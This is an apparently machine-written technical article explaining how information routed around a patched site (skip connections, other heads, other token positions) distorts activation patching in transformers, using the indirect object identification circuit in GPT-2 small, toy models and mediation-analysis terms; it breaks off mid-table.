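# How Information Routed Around a Patched Site Misleads Activation Patching in Transformers

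## What patching one site measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the algorithms that trained networks carry out, use it mostly on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

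When the same information also reaches the output by another route, the change in output after a patch is not a reliable sign of whether the patched part matters. Transformers have such routes almost everywhere, which undermines the usual reading that a large change means the part matters and little or no change means it does not. Explaining why requires treating the network as a causal graph and distinguishing the several effects that a patch might measure.

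### The transformer as a causal graph

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token it computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At every token position the model carries a vector called the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding of the token, a learned vector that stands for it, and every layer then reads from the stream and adds its own result:

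stream after layer = stream before layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. An attention head works across positions. At position *i* it computes a query from the stream there, and a key and a value from the stream at *i* and at every earlier position *j*. The match between the query and each key sets a weight *a*(*i*, *j*), and the weights sum to one. The head adds the weighted sum of the values, after a linear map, to the stream at *i*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. Only attention heads do this, so at least one of them must have moved any information about an earlier word that is present at the last position.

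Every layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final stream at each position is the sum of the embedding and all the head and MLP outputs at that position. Each component therefore feeds every later component, including those many layers away. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the transformer as a directed graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an arrow from one node to another whenever the first's output can contribute to the second. The skip connection carries the stream past each layer unchanged. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it.

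*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats this computational graph as a structural causal model, the formal object that statisticians use to reason about interventions. The prompt comes from outside the model, and fixed functions determine every activation from it. An intervention, written do(*Z* = *z*′), replaces the function that computes *Z* with the constant *z*′. This removes all arrows into *Z* but keeps all arrows out of it. Unlike in epidemiology, the graph is known exactly, including every parameter, and the same case can be rerun as often as one likes.

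A site is a single activation that an experimenter can replace at one layer and one token position, either a component's output or the residual stream. The bypass of a site consists of every route from input to output that does not pass through it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that the architecture guarantees a bypass for every component. The skip connection carries information around the component, and if the component is a head, so do the other heads in its layer. Patching the whole residual stream at one position also replaces what the skip connection carries there, but it does not replace the streams at other positions.

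### The task and the measure

The standard test bed for these questions is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

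Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Only differences between logits matter, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

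### A patching experiment in both directions

The original sentence is the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt Wang and colleagues kept the grammar and put in three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer. Noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, then goes as follows:

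1. Run the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activation at the chosen site.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the site with the saved activation, and let the model recompute everything after it.
4. Compare the logit difference with the one from step 1.

In denoising, the experimenter instead saves the site's activation from the clean run, writes it into the corrupted run, and checks whether the clean behaviour returns. Practice has changed little since. *PatchLens* (2026) still describes two prompts and three forward passes. The experimenter copies an activation from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

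Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating noising and denoising as mirror images, because noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose that an output needs both component A and component B. Noising either one breaks the output, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, denoising A alone restores the output, but noising A alone has no effect, because B still works. Denoising can also miss earlier components. A clean activation from a late layer already holds the results of all the clean computation before it, so restoring it can bring back the behaviour even though the earlier components that produced it stay corrupted and have no effect when patched one by one.

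A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted sentence swaps the two names but keeps the repetition, a component that only detects a repeated name does nearly the same thing in both runs. In an example from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising with three unrelated names ranks induction head 5.5 (head 5 in layer 5, both counted from zero) second among all 144 heads. When the names are swapped instead, none of the circuit's four induction heads, including 5.5, ranks in the top 26.

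### The heads that do the task

Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out most of the task. They sorted them into seven groups, named for what they do on these sentences:

- **Previous Token Heads** (2 heads) copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it.
- **Duplicate Token Heads** (3) act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where.
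- **Induction Heads** (4) deliver the same signal by another route, through what the Previous Token Heads have written.
- **S-Inhibition Heads** (4) carry that signal from the second "John" to the last position, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence.)
- **Name Mover Heads** (3: heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
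- **Negative Name Mover Heads** (2: heads 10.7 and 11.10) do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- **Backup Name Mover Heads** (8) do little of this normally, but several take over the copying once an experimenter removes the Name Mover Heads.

GPT-2 small is an old model, and the circuit was never complete. Wang and colleagues themselves found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Researchers keep returning to the circuit because people worked it out by hand, one group of heads at a time, so they can check a measurement against it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this in 2026 with 1,000 pairs of prompts and found most groups consistent, though the backup heads varied.

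### Effects of the input and effects of the site

Let *x* be the clean prompt and *x*′ the corrupted one. The site's activation is *m* on *x* and *m*′ on *x*′. *Y*(*x*, *m*′) is the logit difference when the model runs on *x* with the site set to *m*′. Without patching, the logit difference on *x* is *Y*(*x*), which equals *Y*(*x*, *m*).

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" are used for two different questions. One, from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; the paper dates from 2001), is about the input. When the prompt changes from *x*′ to *x*, the output changes by *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*′), and the question is how much of that change passes through the site and how much bypasses it. Statisticians call the site a mediator, a variable that passes on part of a cause's influence. The direct effect is *Y*(*x*, *m*′) − *Y*(*x*′), the change in output when the prompt changes but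 the site keeps *m*′, its value under *x*′.

McGrath and colleagues ask about the site. The cause is now the change from *m* to *m*′ while the prompt stays clean. The total effect of the site is *Y*(*x*, *m*′) − *Y*(*x*), with everything after the site recomputed. For the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same replacement but holds all later components at their clean values, so that the change can reach the output only along the skip connections. The indirect effect is the complement: the site's own contribution goes back to its clean value, and the later components take the values to which the patch had driven them. (The formula in *The Hydra Effect* takes those values from the run on the other prompt, which would also let in changes that never came from the site. The paper's description, that the change flows by every path except the direct one, avoids this.)

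"Direct effect" can therefore mean either the effect that bypasses the site or the effect that goes from the site to the output without passing through any later component. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Let the input *u* be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the site copy it, so *m* = *u*. One later component reads both and computes *c* = 2*m* + 3*u*, and the output is the sum *Y* = *u* + *m* + *c*. The output is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

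| Quantity | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the input | clean output − corrupted output | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| Direct effect of the input, avoiding the site | clean input with *m* = 0, minus corrupted output | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Effect of the input through the site, by noising | clean output, minus clean input with *m* = 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Effect of the input through the site, by denoising | corrupted input with *m* = 1, minus corrupted output | 3 − 0 = 3 |
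| Total effect of the site | clean input with *m* = 0, minus clean output | 4 − 7 = −3 |
| Direct effect of the site | the same, but *c* keeps its clean value 5 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Indirect effect of the site | *m* back at 1, but *c* at its patched value 3 | 5 − 7 = −2 |

The input's direct effect is 4, and 3 units of it pass through the later component *c*, which the site's direct effect leaves out. "The direct effect" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it is the input's or the site's.

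Only a site at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next-token logits, as McGrath and colleagues observe, because a change at any other position must pass through at least one attention head to reach them. A Duplicate Token Head, which works at the second "John", therefore has a direct effect of zero however much the task depends on it. For a site at the last position, a shortcut is to multiply the component's output by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the result direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If the scale factor of the final normalisation step is held fixed, this result equals, up to sign, the direct effect of setting the component's output to zero.

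Wang and colleagues define "direct effect" in yet another way. They patch only along chosen paths, and their direct effect includes routes through MLPs and excludes only routes through other attention heads. Their figures therefore cannot be compared with those of McGrath and colleagues without adjustment.

### One patch, two names

The table lists the same pair of runs twice. Noising a site yields only two outputs, *Y*(*x*) and *Y*(*x*, *m*′). Subtracting them in one order gives the total effect of the site, and subtracting them in the other order gives what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect of the input through the site. These two effects differ only in sign. The effect is total when the site is considered the cause and indirect when the prompt is.

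Papers use "natural indirect effect" for both denoising and noising, so readers have to check which input the model was running on. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl adopted the definition and renamed it "natural". Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the input at its reference value and changes only the mediator, which is denoising when the corrupted prompt is the reference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect and keeps "natural" for noising. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the conflict by calling both effects natural, one "pure" and the other "total".

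One of Pearl's own examples shows how much can hang on this. A patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Let treatment be the clean condition and aspirin the site, and suppose that aspirin alone does nothing. Noising means giving the drug and withholding the aspirin: the recovery disappears, so the whole effect seems to run through aspirin. Denoising means withholding the drug and giving the aspirin: nothing happens, and the effect through aspirin seems to be zero. Both answers are correct. The bookkeeping also works out, because the input's direct effect and the noising effect always sum to the total:

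*Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*′) = [*Y*(*x*, *m*′) − *Y*(*x*′)] + [*Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*, *m*′)]

If the denoising effect replaces the last bracket, the terms may not add up to the total. For this patient, they are 0 + 0, but the total is 1. The two directions agreed in the toy model only because it was linear. In general, they differ by an interaction between the site and its bypass.

### In what sense the bypass confounds

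The bypass can cause confounding in an observational study, but not in a patching experiment. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without one acting on the other. If a researcher only recorded activations over many prompts and correlated them with the logit difference, the prompt would be a confounder, because it affects both the site and, through the bypass, the output. In patching, the experimenter sets the site's value, which cuts every causal arrow into the site and leaves no hidden variable to explain the change in output.

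Mediation theory offers a closer parallel. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states a condition, proved by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl in 2005, under which natural effects can be identified from population data. Roughly, the treatment must not cause something that influences both the mediator and the outcome. They called a variable that breaks this condition a recanting witness, because it would have to take one value for the mediator and another for the outcome. The residual stream just before a site is such a variable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues rest part of their case on this, but only part of the difficulty applies to transformers. With patients, the natural effects can't be identified, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. With a transformer, one more forward pass is enough, using the site's value from the corrupted run and everything else from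 the clean run. Anyone with the weights can compute *Y*(*x*, *m*′) exactly.

The mistake comes afterwards, when readers take that number for a different quantity. During a noising patch the clean prompt still drives the whole bypass, so the result measures how much the output changes if this site alone carries the corrupted value. Readers often want to know something else, such as whether the site holds the relevant information or how much it would contribute by itself. *PatchLens* infers that if the output does not change, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere", but the site may have encoded it too. In the toy model the site is a perfect copy of the input, so *u* can be read from it without error, yet noising it removes only 3 of the 7 units. If the later component used only the larger of its two copies of *u*, and the output depended on that component alone, noising the site would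 remove nothing.

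## Information carried past the site by skip connections

The information that skip connections carry past a patched site can distort the patching score, by an amount that depends on how later layers combine that information with the site's output. Four forward passes are enough to measure the distortion.

### What goes past the site

In GPT-2, a layer's heads first add their outputs to the stream, and its MLP then reads the result and adds its own. Elhage and colleagues show that the sum over heads is exact. The heads' results are usually stacked and multiplied by one output matrix, which can be split into blocks so that each head has its own term. Patching one head therefore replaces one term. In GPT-2 small, the outputs of the layer's other 11 heads and the stream from before the layer bypass the patched head and still come from the unpatched input. When an MLP is patched, the stream after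 attention bypasses it. In models that feed attention and the MLP the same input in parallel, such as the Pythia family, the layer's MLP output also bypasses a patched head, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues note.

With *m* and *m*′ again as the site's clean and corrupted outputs, let *r* and *r*′ be the rest of the sum in the two runs. Later layers receive only the total. (If the experimenter patches a head at a single token position, *r* also covers the streams at the other positions, and the algebra stays the same.)

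### The four runs

Site and bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs:

| Site | Bypass | Sum that later layers receive | Output | Name of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | *r* + *m* | *Y*(*x*) | clean run |
| clean | corrupted | *r*′ + *m* | *Y*(*x*′, *m*) | denoising |
| corrupted | clean | *r* + *m*′ | *Y*(*x*, *m*′) | noising |
| corrupted | corrupted | *r*′ + *m*′ | *Y*(*x*′) | corrupted run |

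Vaidvanathan and colleagues build three quantities from these outputs:

- pure indirect effect = *Y*(*x*′, *m*) − *Y*(*x*′), which is the denoising effect
- pure direct effect = *Y*(*x*, *m*′) − *Y*(*x*′), the effect of the bypass while the site stays corrupted
- interaction = *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*′, *m*) − *Y*(*x*, *m*′) + *Y*(*x*′)

Add the interaction to the pure indirect effect, and *Y*(*x*′, *m*) and *Y*(*x*′) cancel. What remains is *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*, *m*′), the noising effect. Add the pure direct effect as well, and *Y*(*x*, *m*′) cancels too, leaving the total effect of the input:

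noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

In the linear toy model of the previous section, the four outputs were 7, 3, 4 and 0, so the interaction is 7 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 0.

The interaction is the amount by which the site's effect grows when the bypass changes from corrupted to clean. The formula is symmetric, so the interaction is also the amount by which the bypass's effect grows when the site changes from corrupted to clean. The four outputs give no basis for assigning it to the site, but noising includes all of it in the site's score. By one of Pearl's theorems, the total effect equals the pure indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from *x* to *x*′. That reverse effect is *Y*(*x*′, *m*) − *Y*(*x*), so subtracting it assigns the whole interaction to the bypass.

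Epidemiologists also use Tyler VanderWeele's finer split into four terms. In *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the extra term depends on a reference level the analyst picks for the mediator, and it disappears if that level is the mediator's baseline value. Patching uses this value, *m*′, so three terms are enough.

### Either copy, or both

Two small examples show how much the two directions can differ. In both, the site *a* and the bypass *b* are each 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

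| | Output min(1, *a* + *b*) | Output *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Site clean, bypass corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Site corrupted, bypass clean | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising (pure indirect) effect | 1 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses the site in the first case, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR circuit, and denoising misses it in the second, which they call an AND circuit. In their circuits, both inputs to a gate are components. In a transformer, everything that bypasses the site can act as the second input, so a single head can be one of a gate's two inputs even when no other head does anything similar.

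In another of their invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The skip connection carries the embedding of "Peace" past the head to the neuron. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head breaks the completion, but denoising the head does not restore it, because the neuron receives "Nobel" together with a random word.

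Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, applied the distinction to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to one later component. They ran automated searches on GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search kept it, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same component on the indirect object task. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing a second additive edge made the damage much larger. The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges typically joined heads with different functions.

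The accuracy of the labels depends on how closely the two searches match. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the other, some additive edges are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues also concede that circuits combining both directions reproduce the model's output no better than circuits from noising alone. Researchers still use the method. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), for example, separates edges the same way.

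### How large the interaction can be

Real heads are seldom pure gates, so it helps to know what controls the size of the interaction. The four sums in the table of runs are the corners of a parallelogram in the space of stream vectors. Its sides are Δ*m* = *m* − *m*′ and Δ*r* = *r* − *r*′. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at this point into the logit difference. Noising measures the change in Ψ along the side where the bypass is clean, and denoising measures it along the opposite side, where the bypass is corrupted. The two differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction Δ*m* changes between one side and the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues integrate that change over the parallelogram and obtain

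interaction = Δ*m*ᵀ *H* Δ*r*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. A bound follows:

|interaction| ≤ ‖Δ*m*‖ × ‖Δ*r*‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

The curvature at a point is the largest absolute value of the second derivative there along any direction of unit length. The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives, as softmax, the usual normalisation steps and smooth activation functions such as GPT-2's do. In the product example, the mixed second derivative of *a* × *b* is 1 everywhere and both changes have length 1, so the interaction is +1. The function min(1, *a* + *b*) has a kink where *a* + *b* = 1, so the formula doesn't apply to it, although the definition by four runs does.

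The interaction is zero if the corruption leaves either the site or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing each one alone add up to the effect of changing both, as they do when the later layers act as a linear map plus a constant across the parallelogram.

Since the bound is a product of two distances, prompts that produce similar activations should produce little interaction. For small changes, the pure indirect effect is itself roughly proportional to Δ*m*, so moving the site only part of the way reduces the effect and the interaction together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of six heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. To make the interaction small relative to the effect, an experimenter must also reduce the bypass distance by choosing a more similar prompt.

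In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 models with prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They replaced "she" with "he", patched the attention weights of single heads, and measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of "was screaming" and "was caring". They were surprised to find that the pure direct and pure indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. They showed that this sum holds when noising and denoising give the same effect, and warned that a nonlinear model does not guarantee it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near match to the corruption, which changes a single pronoun. The total effect was also small, with the swap raising the ratio by about 25% on average in GPT-2 small.

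The performance measure also matters, because Ψ includes it. Suppose the site and the bypass each add 1 to the logit difference, with no interaction. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so on that scale the four outputs are *e*², *e*, *e* and 1, and the interaction is (*e* − 1)², or about 2.95. Using probabilities can also create an interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Any claim that a head interacts with the rest of the model therefore needs to specify the measure.

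### Compiled models have little of it

Tracr compiles short human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on the compiled models because they know the correct circuits in advance. It stores the program's variables in separate parts of the residual stream, at right angles to one another, and an operation takes in only those variables that it uses. A site can therefore interact with its bypass only if some operation reads both the site's output and something else that the corruption changes, as when it compares two counts.

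Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from a benchmark called InterpBench. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every site and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where a patch changed the output. Trained models don't keep their components this separate. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can avoid interacting by writing to disjoint subspaces, but the residual stream has limited room, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A method can therefore do well on Tracr models without being tested on the interactions it would encounter in GPT-2.

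### Noising and denoising rank heads differently

Most studies use patching scores to decide which components to examine, so a shift in the scores does little harm if the components stay in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in both directions and computed the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
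|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (the end year of a war, say, must follow its start year) | last two digits of the start year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
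| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | last two digits of the start year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern has been attributed to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The comparison within the indirect object task supports this explanation, since the model and task stay fixed while the corruption changes. The explanation is weaker across tasks. The greater-than prompts differ in only two digits, yet the rankings agree no better than they do when the indirect object prompts are given three new names. Prompts that look alike can produce different activations, and the curvature of the later layers also affects how well the rankings agree.

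A correlation over all 144 heads also weights the order of unimportant heads as heavily as the order of important ones. Most heads in GPT-2 small have interactions near zero on this task, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how these heads are ranked. But the scores of individual heads show that much of it comes from heads with larger effects.

### What each ranking misses

The figures below are means over 1,000 pairs of prompts on the indirect object task, where each corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. Effects are in logit difference, and the 144 heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

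| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
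| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure indirect effect in the model. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers it by only 0.294. In the clean run, the rest of the model still runs on the clean prompt and produces most of the answer without the head, partly because later components compensate for the loss. For head 9.6, the interaction outweighs the pure effect, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this Name Mover Head harms the task.

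By contrast, the heads that detect the repeated name (Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads) have pure effects close to zero, apart from one Duplicate Token Head at −0.142, and their noising scores come from the interaction. Their output helps later heads choose between "Mary" and "John", but the corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring one of these heads there leaves the later heads with neither name to choose. The S-Inhibition Heads, which pass the signal on, behave similarly, with pure effects between −0.02 and 0.25.

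The circuit has 26 heads, so a natural test is to compare it with the top 26 heads from each list. The top 26 by noising include 19 of the circuit's heads. They miss head 9.6, four of the backup heads, including 9.0, and the two Negative Name Mover Heads. The top 26 by denoising include only 14. They contain all three Name Mover Heads and seven of the eight backup heads, but miss head 8.6, which ranks first by noising, and eight of the nine heads that detect the repetition. Together, the two selections cover 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three are the Negative Name Mover Heads and backup head 11.2, which rank at the bottom of both lists because they lower the score of the right name. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would recover these three.

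These counts assume the published circuit is correct, which is generous for the backup heads. Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight arbitrarily from heads whose effect passed a 2% threshold after they had removed the Name Mover Heads. Only four of the eight behave like Name Mover Heads. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs is also larger than the mean, so a head's average score is a poor guide to its effect on any one sentence.

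### Reporting the interaction instead of removing it

Subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by the pure indirect effect amounts to denoising, which misses the heads that detect the repetition. Choosing prompts so similar that the interaction disappears can hide the same heads, as happens when swapping the two names brings the rankings into agreement at 0.919. Heimersheim and Nanda do recommend narrow changes for exploration, partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less so, which fits the bound.

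Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise researchers to report and study the interaction. They take this from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction term can describe a real process. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals once the reflux stops. The inflammation is on the causal path but has an effect only while the reflux continues, so its whole effect is interaction. Radiation that destroys the gonads, however, causes infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, it is useful to know that head 5.5 matters only when the rest of the model has the clean prompt, and an analysis that discards the interaction misses this.

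The case for reporting both noising and denoising scores is strong. The same clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every site, so a study that already noises each site needs only one more forward pass per site to denoise it. One score is enough when the interaction is near zero, because the two directions then agree for those prompts and that measure. But no single score can represent a head's importance when the interaction is as large as in head 9.9.

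The interaction value is harder to interpret, because it is positive both for head 5.5, which supports the task, and for head 10.7, which works against it. A negative value suggests redundancy but doesn't identify which component the head is redundant with. Head 10.10 has a negative interaction, for example, but removing the Name Mover Heads hardly changes its effect. The patterns within groups also have exceptions. Three of the eight backup heads have positive interactions, though two of these are close to zero. The positive interaction of the Negative Name Mover Heads comes almost entirely from 10.7, since that of 11.10 is only 0.021.

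Vaidvanathan and colleagues relied on the existing hand-made map of the circuit to interpret their numbers. They say that in a model whose functions are less cleanly separated, one head's interaction would mix many relationships and be difficult to interpret. Most models that researchers study today have no such map. In those models, a large interaction is a good reason to patch the site again with parts of its bypass corrupted too, because the value for a single site cannot show which part of the bypass the interaction depends on.

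## Information held at other token positions and read again later

The streams at all the other token positions are part of a site's bypass, and any later attention head can read from them. A patch at one position can therefore mislead in four ways:

- It comes too late, after attention has copied the information elsewhere.
- It comes too early, and the position later reads the unpatched information again.
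- Several positions each carry a small share of the information.
- It changes keys or queries, so that attention reads from a different place.

### A signal that attention reads twice

Take an invented model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The two prompts differ in one word, at the source position, and the model answers at the end position. A head in layer 3 copies half of the signal from the source to the end position, and a head in layer 8 fetches the other half. The output is the sum of what arrives, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising the stream at one or both positions gives these outputs:

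| Clean stream inserted after | Source position only | End position only | Both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| layers 0–2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| layers 3–7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| layers 8–11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching in the clean source activation at any layer up to 2 restores the whole signal, because neither head has read the source yet. From layer 3 to layer 7, the first head has already copied its corrupted half, so patching can restore only the second half. From layer 8 on, no head reads the source, so the score is zero even though the source still holds the whole signal.

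The end position shows the opposite pattern. Before layer 3 it has received nothing, so its clean and corrupted streams are identical and the patch changes nothing. Between the two reads, the patch supplies one clean half, but the head in layer 8 then reads in the other half, which is still corrupted. In these five layers, patching any single site restores at most half of the output, while patching the two sites together restores all of it.

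The results in the middle rows depend on how the model combines the halves. If the answer needs both (the AND case of the previous section), denoising either position alone between the reads restores nothing, so the signal seems to vanish in layer 3 and return in layer 8. If one half is enough (the OR case), denoising either position alone restores everything.

### Reading a map of layers and positions

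Researchers usually plot such scores as a heat map with one cell for each layer and position. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) that two corners of this map are fixed in advance. They changed one family relation in a short story and tried to restore the original answer. Patching the embedding of the changed word must restore it completely, and so must patching the last layer at the last position, from which the model computes its answer. These two corners are therefore always bright, and readers learn about the model only from where the brightness moves between them.

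Like any patching score, each cell measures the effect of patching a site, not how much information the site holds. In the invented model, the source position holds the full signal in all 12 layers, but its scores fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0 across them.

Changes from one layer to the next are easier to interpret. When the patch moves from just before a layer to just after it, the score falls if other positions read from the patched position in that layer, since they now read the corrupted version. The score rises if the patched position takes in information from elsewhere in that layer, since the patch now includes the clean version of that information. If a position does both in the same layer, the two effects may cancel and leave its score flat. In layer 3, the fall at the source and the rise at the end position together suggest that the end position reads from the source, though either change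 alone would be weaker evidence.

According to Curth and colleagues, if patching the changed word still works at a late layer, the information may not have left that position yet, or the last position may read it directly from there. If patching the last position already works before the final layer, they infer that all the needed information has arrived and that no later layer adds conflicting information. Curth and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, so their maps cannot show patches that push the answer the wrong way.

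A map from a real model has the same shape as the example. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, whether a goal was short-term or long-term. One prompt of a pair had a goal like cooking a warm dinner for the family, the other a goal like becoming a top chef in the city. Averaged over 160 pairs, denoising the stream worked in three bands:

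- at the words of the goal, in layers 0 to 19
- at the words "short-term or long-term", in layers 12 to 26
- at the last token, in layers 20 to 35

In the first 20 layers, the model processes the goal at other token positions, although these layers' effect at the last token is indistinguishable from zero. The third band therefore doesn't show that they contribute nothing.

The patching map also depends on the kind of site patched. In the invented model, patching the attention output at the end position would give a score of 0.5 in layers 3 and 8 and zero elsewhere, which shows that the two reads happen in those layers. The residual stream accumulates what the heads write, so its scores rise and stay high. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found this difference at the last token, where the stream's score rises steadily from layer 20 to layer 27, but the largest effects of attention outputs are in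 layers 21, 24, 26 and 30.

### Too late and too early

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, caught both errors in one experiment. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options in a single pass. Each option consists of a name and a description, with a marker token in front, and the model computes the option's score at the marker. When the experimenters moved every name onto another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name instead of the description. They then copied clean streams from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped names. The scores below give the share of the lost margin that the patch restored for the correct description, on 160 questions:

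| Clean streams inserted after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
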